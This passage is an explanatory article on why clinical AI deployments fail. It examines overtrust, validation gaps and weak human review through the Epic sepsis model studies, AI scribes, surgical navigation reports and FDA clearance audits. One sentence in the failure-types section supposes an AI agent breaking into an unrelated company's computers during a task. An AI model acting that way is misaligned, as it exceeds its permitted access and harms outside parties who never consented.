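# Why AI deployments fail in high-risk research and clinical work: overtrust, missing validation and weak supervision

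## What counts as a failure, and how do the three causes fit together?

A healthy London man in his mid-twenties was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes. Annie, an AI tool that summarises incoming documents for doctors' practices, had wrongly recorded his hospital visit for tonsillitis as probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes. A member of staff spotted the mistake but accidentally saved the wrong version of the file. Nolan reported the case in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (2025).

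An AI deployment is the use of an AI system in real work, where its output can affect a patient, a research finding or an outside party. Three causes recur in accounts of failed deployments at hospitals, scientific laboratories and AI companies. People believed the output when they had reason to doubt it (overtrust). Nobody had tested the system under the conditions in which it was used (missing validation). The people whose job was to catch errors could not or did not catch them (weak supervision).

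### Four kinds of failure

Injury to a patient is the most serious failure, and it is often hard to trace to the software. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In the device's first three years or so on the market, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, and the FDA has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people reported injured by November 2025. These reports do not establish that the AI was at fault, because FDA reports do not determine causes and raw counts give no rate per operation. The device's present owner says there is no credible evidence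 of a causal link.

A false scientific result may not injure anyone, but other researchers can build on it. One research team trained a model that appeared to predict hip fractures from X-rays. When the team compared patients of similar age, sex and symptoms, whose X-rays were ordered with the same priority and taken on the same kind of scanner, the model did hardly better than chance. Anyone who had stopped at the first result would have wrongly concluded that the model could recognize fractures from the bone itself.

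Harm to an outside party is harm to people or organisations that never agreed to take part. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as code or internet access, could break into the computers of a company unrelated to its task.

Other tools do no harm but don't help anyone either, and their users eventually stop using them, after money and staff time have been wasted. *Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Settings* (Fihn, Saria and colleagues, 2022) found few examples of AI in routine care and only sparse evidence that it improved processes or outcomes. Evidence for health apps was similarly limited. More than 320,000 were available, but an overview of the research on stand-alone apps found only 23 randomised trials, 11 of which showed a meaningful effect.

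A setting is high-risk when errors do serious harm, are hard to see at the time and take long to reverse. Surgery inside the skull clearly meets the first condition. Medical notes better illustrate the second. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England had found wrong drugs and wrong diagnoses in the output of AI scribes, programs that turn a consultation into written notes. Twenty-seven such products are in use. Their errors are hard to spot because a wrong drug name in a tidy note looks just like a right one. The London patient's case illustrates the third condition. His false record included doses for medicines he was not taking, and once on file it apparently led to the screening invitation, even though a member of staff had already noticed the mistake. He learned what was in the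 record when a nurse questioned the diabetes diagnosis at a routine blood test.

### Overtrust, validation and supervision

Overtrust, or overreliance, means accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy on the case warrants. A pharmacist who nearly always follows a tool that is nearly always correct is not overtrusting it. People can also trust a system too little. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) uses "trust miscalibration" for both accepting bad advice without scrutiny and rejecting an accurate system after one visible mistake. Older work on automation calls these errors misuse and disuse, and disuse is one way a sound tool ends up abandoned.

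Validation means testing whether a model works satisfactorily for patients whose data were not used to build it. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) adopts this definition. The same idea applies to any system whose users will encounter cases that its developers did not.

Supervision covers the people and procedures that should stop a wrong output before it does damage. It usually relies on a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve an output before it takes effect. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician in this role the "final filter", but cautions that the arrangement assumes reviewers are effective and consistent, which is not always true. The London practice required human review of every document before filing, according to the health service's representative, and the reviewer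 did notice the error.

### Reading the accuracy figures

Most medical prediction models give each patient a score. The most common summary of how well the scores work is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also called the c-statistic. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hip-fracture model had an AUROC of 0.78 on its test images. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) recount in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that the figure fell to 0.67 after matching on patient characteristics, and to 0.52 after also matching on scanner and hospital process.

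To act on a score, a hospital has to choose a threshold above which the model raises an alert. Sensitivity is then the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. The person who receives an alert needs a different number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are correct. PPV depends on how common the condition is:

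PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Breast screening shows how much this matters, since fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer. In an invented example, 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, and a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. It flags 72 of the 80 cancers and also 992 of the 9,920 healthy women, so its PPV is 72 out of 1,064, or about 7%. On a test set in which half the women have cancer, the same tool's PPV would be 90%. Such test sets are common. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) explains that a trial with a realistic share of cancers would take too long, and adds that the high share may also change how the human readers perform.

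A model with a good AUROC can still be poorly calibrated, meaning that the risks it predicts are too high or too low. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, kept an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85 in British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011. By the end of that period, it predicted an average mortality of 7.6%, but only 2.8% of patients died. It still ranked patients properly, but a surgeon who quoted its percentages to patients would, on average, have greatly overstated their risk.

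### The ladder of validation

Tests of a model can be ranked by how closely they match the conditions of use. Internal validation ranks lowest. Developers test the model on held-out data from the same source as the training data, such as a random fifth of the patients. This can reveal overfitting, where the model has learned accidents of its training sample, but not reliance on something peculiar to the hospital, because the held-out patients came through the same hospital. The hip-fracture model scored 0.78 on a random split of this kind.

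External validation tests a model on data from places or periods that played no part in building it. Performance often drops. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 externally. About a third of that fall arose because the new patients resembled one another more, which makes them harder for any model to rank. The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool in many US hospitals, became a standard cautionary case because it also performed worse outside its developer's own tests. Not every model drops this much. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, an October 2026 review of models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, describes one whose AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.60 and another whose AUROC barely changed, from 0.738 to 0.730. Nobody can know how well a model will hold up without external validation, but only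 15 of the review's 45 studies had done a strictly independent one for their main model.

Prospective validation tests the model on new cases as they arrive, under the conditions of use. An archive contains the complete record of a patient's stay, but on the ward the model has only what staff have entered so far, and results may come late or not at all.

The highest level of validation is a trial in which some patients or clinicians get the tool, others do not, and researchers compare patient outcomes. A model can pass every lower level and still have no effect on outcomes if its alert comes after the doctor has acted or if no useful treatment follows from it. Few models reach this level. According to *Point of View on Outcome Prediction Models in Post-Stroke Motor Recovery*, most models for stroke recovery have only a development study, a few have validation studies, and fewer still have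 impact studies.

Van Calster and colleagues conclude from the variation between places and periods that no model is ever simply "validated". They concede that good results from tens of varied locations would be reassuring, but would not guarantee the same at the next location or in the next year. So they recommend local validation before a model goes live, which means testing it on data from the institution that will use it. Fihn and colleagues likewise ask for retesting at implementation and periodically afterwards.

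### How the causes combine

The figures in this example are invented. An AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. Its users accept 30 (60%) of the wrong ones. A later review misses half of those, so 15 errors take effect.

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 15

An institution learns the error rate through validation. Overtrust raises the acceptance rate, and the quality of supervision determines the miss rate. If the 5% error rate came from the developer's own data and the true rate on the ward is 10%, 30 errors take effect even though users and reviewers behave as before.

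The 5% is plausible, but a real error rate needs a unit, such as errors per sentence or per note. For Pimenta (2025), *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences in clinical notes written by large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind products such as ChatGPT. The hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%. Pimenta works for Tortus AI, a company in this business. If hallucinations fell at random at 1.47% per sentence, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

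"At random" is a large assumption there, and the multiplication above depends on a similar one. Multiplying 0.60 by 0.50 is correct only if the errors that get past the user are no harder for the reviewer than the errors in general. Strigini and colleagues worked this out for a radiologist and a computer aid that both search an X-ray for signs of cancer. The chance that both miss is

P(machine misses) × P(human misses) + covariance

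The covariance measures whether the two tend to fail on the same cases. It is zero if their failures are unrelated and positive if the images that are hard for the machine are also hard for the human. If it is negative, the pair misses fewer cases than multiplying their failure rates would predict. A mediocre tool that is good at detecting the cancers people overlook may therefore be more useful than its own accuracy suggests.

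The same reasoning applies to a user and a later reviewer. Suppose 25 of the 50 invented errors are plausible and 25 are obvious. The user accepts 20 of the plausible ones and 10 of the obvious ones, which is still 60% overall. The reviewer would miss 80% of plausible errors and 20% of obvious ones, which is still half of an even mix. But the user has already removed most of the obvious errors, so the reviewer receives mostly plausible ones. The reviewer misses 16 plausible and 2 obvious errors, a total of 18 out of 30 (60%), instead of the 15 that a 50% miss rate would give.

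Some evidence suggests that human review divides along this line. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a randomised trial at one children's emergency department, where clinicians checked 58 discharge documents drafted by an LLM. They removed 18 of 22 additions that had no support in the patient's chart, but caught 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. The overall miss rate, 20 of 44 errors, is therefore not representative of either type. The numbers are small, and no discrepancy in the final physician-facing records was seriously consequential, so the trial is evidence about what reviewers notice and not about injury.

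### Automation bias, complacency, and two types of error

Automation bias and complacency both describe the human side of these failures and are often confused. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that is usually right. A complacent doctor has stopped checking, while one with automation bias may have the contrary evidence in plain view and still follow the system's advice. The two overlap, but *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) separates them by the type of system error, with incorrect advice triggering automation bias and missing advice revealing complacency.

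The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in experts as well as novices, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and found that simple practice did not eliminate it. Some researchers object to the word "complacency". Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, point out that it blames the operator, who may know that the tool is unreliable and still rely on it to save attention for other work. In their study of breast screening, computer aids led some readers to make extra errors even where readers said they distrusted the tool.

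The resulting errors are of two types. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. For example, participants in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* overlooked more prescribing errors when an alert system gave no alert than when they had no system.

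Omissions need separate attention because the 1,000-output calculation covers only outputs, and a patient the system never flagged produces none. Even a careful reviewer who signs off alerts one by one will not come across that patient. To find such cases, someone has to check a sample of the unflagged patients.

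## Why does a model that tested well fail in a hospital?

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it, and early antibiotics and fluids improve the chance of survival. Its first signs are vague, so a program that reliably predicted it would help doctors a lot. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a program meant to do this, the Epic Sepsis Model. Version 1 was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted items from a patient's record and turns the sum into a risk score. Epic built it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before outside researchers had adequately evaluated it.

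Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They analyzed the scores it had calculated every 15 minutes for 27,697 adults during 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

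At an alert threshold of 6 points out of 100, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 septic patients and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Its PPV was 843 out of 6,971, or 12%, while random alerts would have been right about 7% of the time. Doctors were already treating many of the 843. The model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, one for every 38 stays with an alert.

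Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses. But raising the threshold also makes the model miss more septic patients, and it doesn't change the AUROC, because the AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

Published AUROCs for version 1 range from 0.47 to 0.83, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) note in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Differences between hospitals explain only part of this range. The 0.47 comes from the same Michigan hospital as the 0.63, and the 0.83 comes from a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes. Much of the range depends on which patients the researchers classified as septic and which of the model's scores they included.

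### Antibiotic orders as a predictor

Version 1 used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could identify septic patients partly from treatment a doctor had already ordered. This looks like prediction in tests on past records, but it gives a doctor on the ward no new information.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 4.9% with sepsis, each time excluding more of the later scores.

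| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. Its PPV of 5% is about what random alerts would achieve, since 4.9% of the stays involved sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, a doctor had placed one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. Blood cultures mattered most. When the researchers counted only scores from before a culture order, the AUROC was 0.53. Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage, and it is related to the data leakage that inflates accuracy in research papers.

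Part of the fall occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay. The median septic patient had 22 orders on file when the first sign of treatment appeared, and 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate this effect from leakage, the team built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On this rough comparison, more than half of the Epic model's drop would have happened without any leakage. Removing antibiotics from the inputs would therefore remove a source of leakage from the test, but the model still might not give a good early warning.

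The same weakness appeared as late alerts in two public emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits from 2023. Among septic patients who triggered an alert, half did so only after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, the model's sensitivity was 14.7% and its positive predictive value was 7.6%. The alerts were live during the study, so some may have prompted the orders that researchers later used to identify sepsis.

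### What counted as sepsis

A model learns to predict whatever its developers label as the outcome. For version 1, Epic's label included all cases billed as sepsis and set the onset when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the 2021 study, objected to both choices. Hospitals bill differently, so billing codes do not reliably show who had sepsis. Timing the onset by the clinician's intervention trains the model to find the sepsis that clinicians recognise, when they recognise it, but the patients who most need an alert are those whom clinicians miss. Singh said that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently, and did not accuse Epic of a miscalculation.

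There is no single correct definition of sepsis to replace Epic's, and Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice matters in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran version 2 of the model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in New England without showing clinicians its scores, then evaluated the same predictions for 198,494 encounters under three established definitions. Under Sepsis-3, the research definition on which the hospitals had trained the model, 5,832 encounters involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. Under Medicare's quality measure, 2,366 encounters involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.94. Under the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 3,881 did and the AUROC was 0.85. The share of alerts that were correct (PPV) was 11% under Sepsis-3 and 6% to 7% under the other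 two. Medicare's measure produced the highest AUROC, but its PPV was low because so few patients qualified as septic.

Even Sepsis-3, the favoured research definition, depends on what doctors do. When researchers compute it from hospital records, they require both a culture order and antibiotics as evidence of suspected infection. A septic patient whom everyone overlooked, and who got neither, is counted as not having sepsis. If the model flags that patient, researchers score the alert as false.

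The label a model is trained to predict can also come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025), 153 clinicians at three medical centres read cases based on eight real patients and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Eight cases are few, and clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a written case than when working on a busy ward. But if the figure is roughly right, a model that accurately predicts Sepsis-3 onset two or three hours ahead would still alert clinicians too late to prompt treatment.

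### Different patients

Epic developed version 1 of its sepsis model on records from three health care organisations, none of them Michigan's. Researchers later followed the model through more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. A fast pulse and low blood pressure stand out in someone who came in with a broken wrist, but they are common in intensive care.

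Performance also varies within a single hospital system. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 predicted sepsis within the next eight hours with an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, so it was weakest among the patients at highest risk. Van Calster and colleagues found the same effect in heart-disease models, where patients who resemble one another are harder to rank.

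Individual measurements can also become less useful for detecting sepsis when the patients change. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, compared with 38% in its intensive care unit. Only lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, kept its link in all nine services in the study. Some of that gap may reflect how many patients each service treated, because small groups yield fewer significant results. The machine learning models also held up better across services than fixed-rule scores did, so a model can still work when the patients change if its developers used data from varied patients.

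### One score per stay, or one every 15 minutes

A sepsis model that scores a patient every 15 minutes produces 288 scores over a three-day hospital stay. In scoring per stay, which most studies use, researchers keep only each patient's highest score (for patients who developed sepsis, the highest before it began) and check whether these peaks were higher in patients with sepsis than in the others. In scoring per prediction, they check whether sepsis followed each score within a set time, such as eight hours.

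Tuttle and colleagues evaluated version 2 both per stay and per prediction, using 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Per stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. Per prediction, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

Scoring per stay overstates the model's performance for two reasons. For septic patients, the researchers looked only at the eight hours before onset, so a false alarm on Monday wasn't counted if the patient became septic on Thursday. Patients without sepsis went home after a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise false alarms about them. A nurse who receives an alert on Monday doesn't know whether the patient will become septic on Thursday.

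The 0.62 comes from a preprint on one hospital network, which ran Epic's general version without retraining it on local patients, so it should not be taken as the model's true accuracy. Dutta and colleagues obtained 0.84 with locally trained versions, scored per prediction over eight hours. Per-prediction scores also depend on researchers' choices, above all how long before the event an alert can come and still count as correct. Still, an AUROC for this kind of model means little unless the reader knows which of the two scoring methods produced it.

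### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version replaced the single formula with a large set of decision trees, adopted the Sepsis-3 definition and let each hospital system retrain the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

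The largest independent test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It prospectively followed 227,091 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) at four US health systems, starting the day each system turned on version 2. It compared the systems at whatever score gave a sensitivity of 60%, counting each encounter once.

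| Health system | Encounters | Septic encounters excluded | Sepsis among the rest | Score that gives 60% sensitivity | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 30.1% | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 15.4% | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 9.8% | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 103,818 | 20.0% | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

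Version 1 kept running in the background at all four sites, so the two versions could be compared directly on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold.

It also depended less on what doctors had already noticed. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, at most 0.03 lower than without that limit. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, the AUROC fell slightly under Medicare's definition of sepsis and not at all under the other two. But counting only scores from before the first lactate test lowered the Sepsis-3 AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, so the model may still depend partly on what doctors have noticed.

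This time, Epic's reported AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 also held up outside the company. Local retraining, which all four systems carried out before going live, probably explains part of this result. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study therefore cannot show how the model would perform without it.

The score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its septic patients, and Emory would have had many more false alarms using Michigan's. A hospital can find its own threshold only by running the model on its own patients, which is one reason to use local testing as a safeguard.

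Michigan's 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises users to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because they are erratic. The researchers followed that rule and excluded everyone who became septic within the first hour without a blood count, between 9.8% and 30.1% of septic encounters. Counting those patients as misses would lower Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. That count is harsh, since no model could give much warning about a patient who arrives already septic, but a hospital that expects the tool to catch six in ten of all its septic patients would be disappointed.

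Of every 1,000 Michigan patients who remain after the exclusion, 41 have sepsis. At 60% sensitivity, the model flags 25 of them and misses 16. At 83% specificity, it also flags 17% of the 959 patients without sepsis, or about 163 people. So 25 of the 188 flagged patients have sepsis, which is a PPV of about 13%.

25 / (25 + 163) ≈ 13%

Version 1 had a PPV of 12% at the same hospital in 2021, but comparing the two figures is not a fair measure of progress because the older one came with a sensitivity of 33%, a different definition of sepsis and a higher share of septic patients. The MetroHealth results show how much specificity affects PPV. Sepsis was less than half as common there as at Michigan, which should have made the alerts less reliable, but 20% of them were correct because the model flagged only 4% of the patients without sepsis.

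When staff answer repeated alerts, fewer than 13% of those alerts are correct. For sepsis within the next 12 hours, they would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts for each true case, depending on the site. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think that early false alarms in patients who later became septic had silenced the alerts that would have mattered.

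Whether that burden is acceptable depends on how staff respond to an alert. Checking about eight patients to find one with sepsis may be worthwhile if a nurse only needs to take a quick look at each. But if staff give antibiotics on the alert alone, most of the people treated will not need them. Raising the threshold has limited benefit. At Mass General Brigham, the PPV never exceeded 50%, even at high scores that few patients reached.

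The four-system study is good evidence that version 2 ranks patients better than version 1 did, but not that patients are more likely to survive, which the researchers did not design it to measure. After the 2024 Michigan study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organisations had published on the model's positive effect on patients. One such study, which Dutta and colleagues discuss, found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after staff began receiving alerts. It compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the campaign around the alerts led staff to record milder cases as sepsis, the death rate among recorded cases would fall even if nobody's treatment had improved. Another study, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found that patients with sepsis got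 antibiotics no sooner with the model than without it.

### When the clinic cannot supply the input

Version 2 needs an early blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can take and process one. A clinic's working conditions can cause a model to fail more completely than these differences do, even when the patients and the labels are right. The best-known case is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In earlier tests, the system had matched specialists at reading photographs of the eye. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes what researchers saw when nurses used it in clinics in Thailand.

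Google had designed the system to reject photographs below a set quality, to guard against wrong readings. But nurses were working quickly, often in rooms they could not darken, and the system rejected photographs that were blurred or too dark, including some that a person could have read. The nurse then had to try again or refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a day off work and a long journey for someone with healthy eyes. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, because the system had to send each photograph to a remote server for analysis.

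All of this could have happened without the model misreading a single eye. Google's earlier accuracy figures covered only photographs that were fit to grade, and the Epic model's 60% covers only patients who had a usable score, so both leave out patients for whom the system gave no answer.

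## How much clinical testing do AI medical devices get before they are sold?

The FDA rarely requires a company to test an AI device on patients before selling it. Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. Makers can often do this with laboratory tests or by running the software on stored scans. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had listed by 2023, 668 (96.7%) came through 510(k), according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. Another 20 used the De Novo route, in which the maker of a new kind of device has to show that it is safe and effective. The other three went through premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

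The older device used as a predicate may itself have been cleared because it resembled a still older one. A chain of devices can therefore reach hospitals without any of them having been tested on patients. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* shows that 22.8% of AI devices in orthopaedics had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate. For another 68.6%, the reported testing was a retrospective analysis, usually of stored images, and for 8.6% it was a formal clinical trial.

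### Tools outside device review

Some AI tools don't get even this review. US law defines a medical device by its intended use, so a general-purpose chatbot is not a device if its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment. Doctors told Reuters that many patients use chatbots to diagnose themselves anyway. A single marketing claim can change a product's legal position even if the technology stays the same, according to Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026).

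Congress also excluded some software that advises clinicians, provided the clinicians can check the basis of the advice for themselves. The FDA issued guidance in January 2026 on which functions may qualify. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, which probably helps explain why about three-quarters of the devices on the FDA's list are in radiology.

Risk scores that a hospital builds for its own patients also usually escape review, because the hospital is not selling a product and may regard the score as decision support. Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals as a feature of medical-record software, not as a cleared device. Nobody has a full count of such tools. The FDA says its public list of AI devices is not comprehensive, and it omits software outside device regulation, as GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology*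 (2026) points out. Studies based on that list therefore describe the more closely regulated part of medical AI.

### The audit of 1,357 devices

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for clinical trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for device names alongside words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries of 510(k) devices and searched PubMed for papers that cited them. Reviewers then read the registry entries.

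Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial. Twelve devices had results posted on the registry, and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. For three devices (0.2%), the trial's main outcome was something that directly matters to patients, such as death, stroke or quality of life. These three are counted because their trials measured such an outcome, whether or not patients did better.

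Of the 34 trials, 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure as the main outcome, and 25 enrolled no more than 500 people. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials, while cardiovascular medicine had 126 devices and 12 trials. Percentages can mislead when there are so few trials. For example, a co-author told AuntMinnie, in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, that a third of the radiology trials excluded pregnant women, which amounts to one trial out of three.

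The 2.5% figure almost certainly underestimates the share of devices that had any prospective testing. The team could find a trial through an FDA summary only if the summary gave its registration number, and some summaries were not accessible in full. Summaries are written at clearance, so they cannot list trials that begin later. The PubMed search could find those trials, but only if the paper used the device's name and the outcome words the team searched for. The team did not systematically search for unregistered studies, and companies may hold results they have never published. However, the paper's own table classifies four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective, an error that raises the figure.

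Earlier research by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found much more testing. Of the 521 authorised devices they studied, 226 (43%) lacked published clinical validation data, according to Medical Xpress (2024). MedTech Dive reports that 144 of the rest had retrospective validation and 148 had prospective validation. The researchers defined "prospective" broadly to include any test on data collected after a study began.

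| Researchers | Devices | Evidence they counted | Devices with prospective evidence | Devices with a randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues | 521 | Clinical validation data | 148 (28%) | 22 |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | Studies described in FDA summaries | 53 (8%) | 6 |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | Registered trials linked to the device | 34 (2.5%) | Not reported |

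So some of the 97.5% of AI devices with no registered trial may still have been tried on new patients. The finding about patient outcomes is more robust, because even if the same gaps in the search hid some outcome trials, ten times as many would cover only about 2% of devices.

Abulibdeh and colleagues did not examine devices without AI, so their audit cannot show that AI devices get less testing than others. They acknowledge that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight, because the FDA has monitoring information that it doesn't publish. But hospitals cannot use that information when choosing a product.

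### Does every device need an outcome trial?

Abulibdeh and colleagues want devices tested in stages. The last stage, after clearance, would be trials at several centres that enrol at least 2,000 patients and measure outcomes. They argue that makers have little reason to run such trials now, because investors reward clearance and insurers cover cleared devices even without evidence that patients benefit.

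Even 2,000 patients may be too few. Suppose a tool might reduce deaths from 10% to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.08, this gives about 3,200 patients per group, or 6,400 in total. A trial of 2,000 patients, split evenly, could reliably detect only a fall from 10% to about 6.5% or lower. Companies also update their software often, so the version in the trial may be obsolete by the time the results arrive.

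Trials on this scale for more than a thousand devices would be hard to justify. If a program only measures the size of a tumour on a scan, researchers can compare its measurements with those of experts, and doctors already know how to use them. An outcome trial is most valuable for a program that tells doctors whom to treat, since even accurate advice may not help patients. Such trials are feasible, since a few have already measured outcomes.

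Some tests cost less than a trial of thousands of patients but reveal more than an accuracy test on old scans. One is shadow deployment, in which the software processes real cases as they arrive but clinicians do not see its output. This would reveal many of the problems that affected the first version of Epic's sepsis model, without exposing any patient to a wrong alert.

### Recalls

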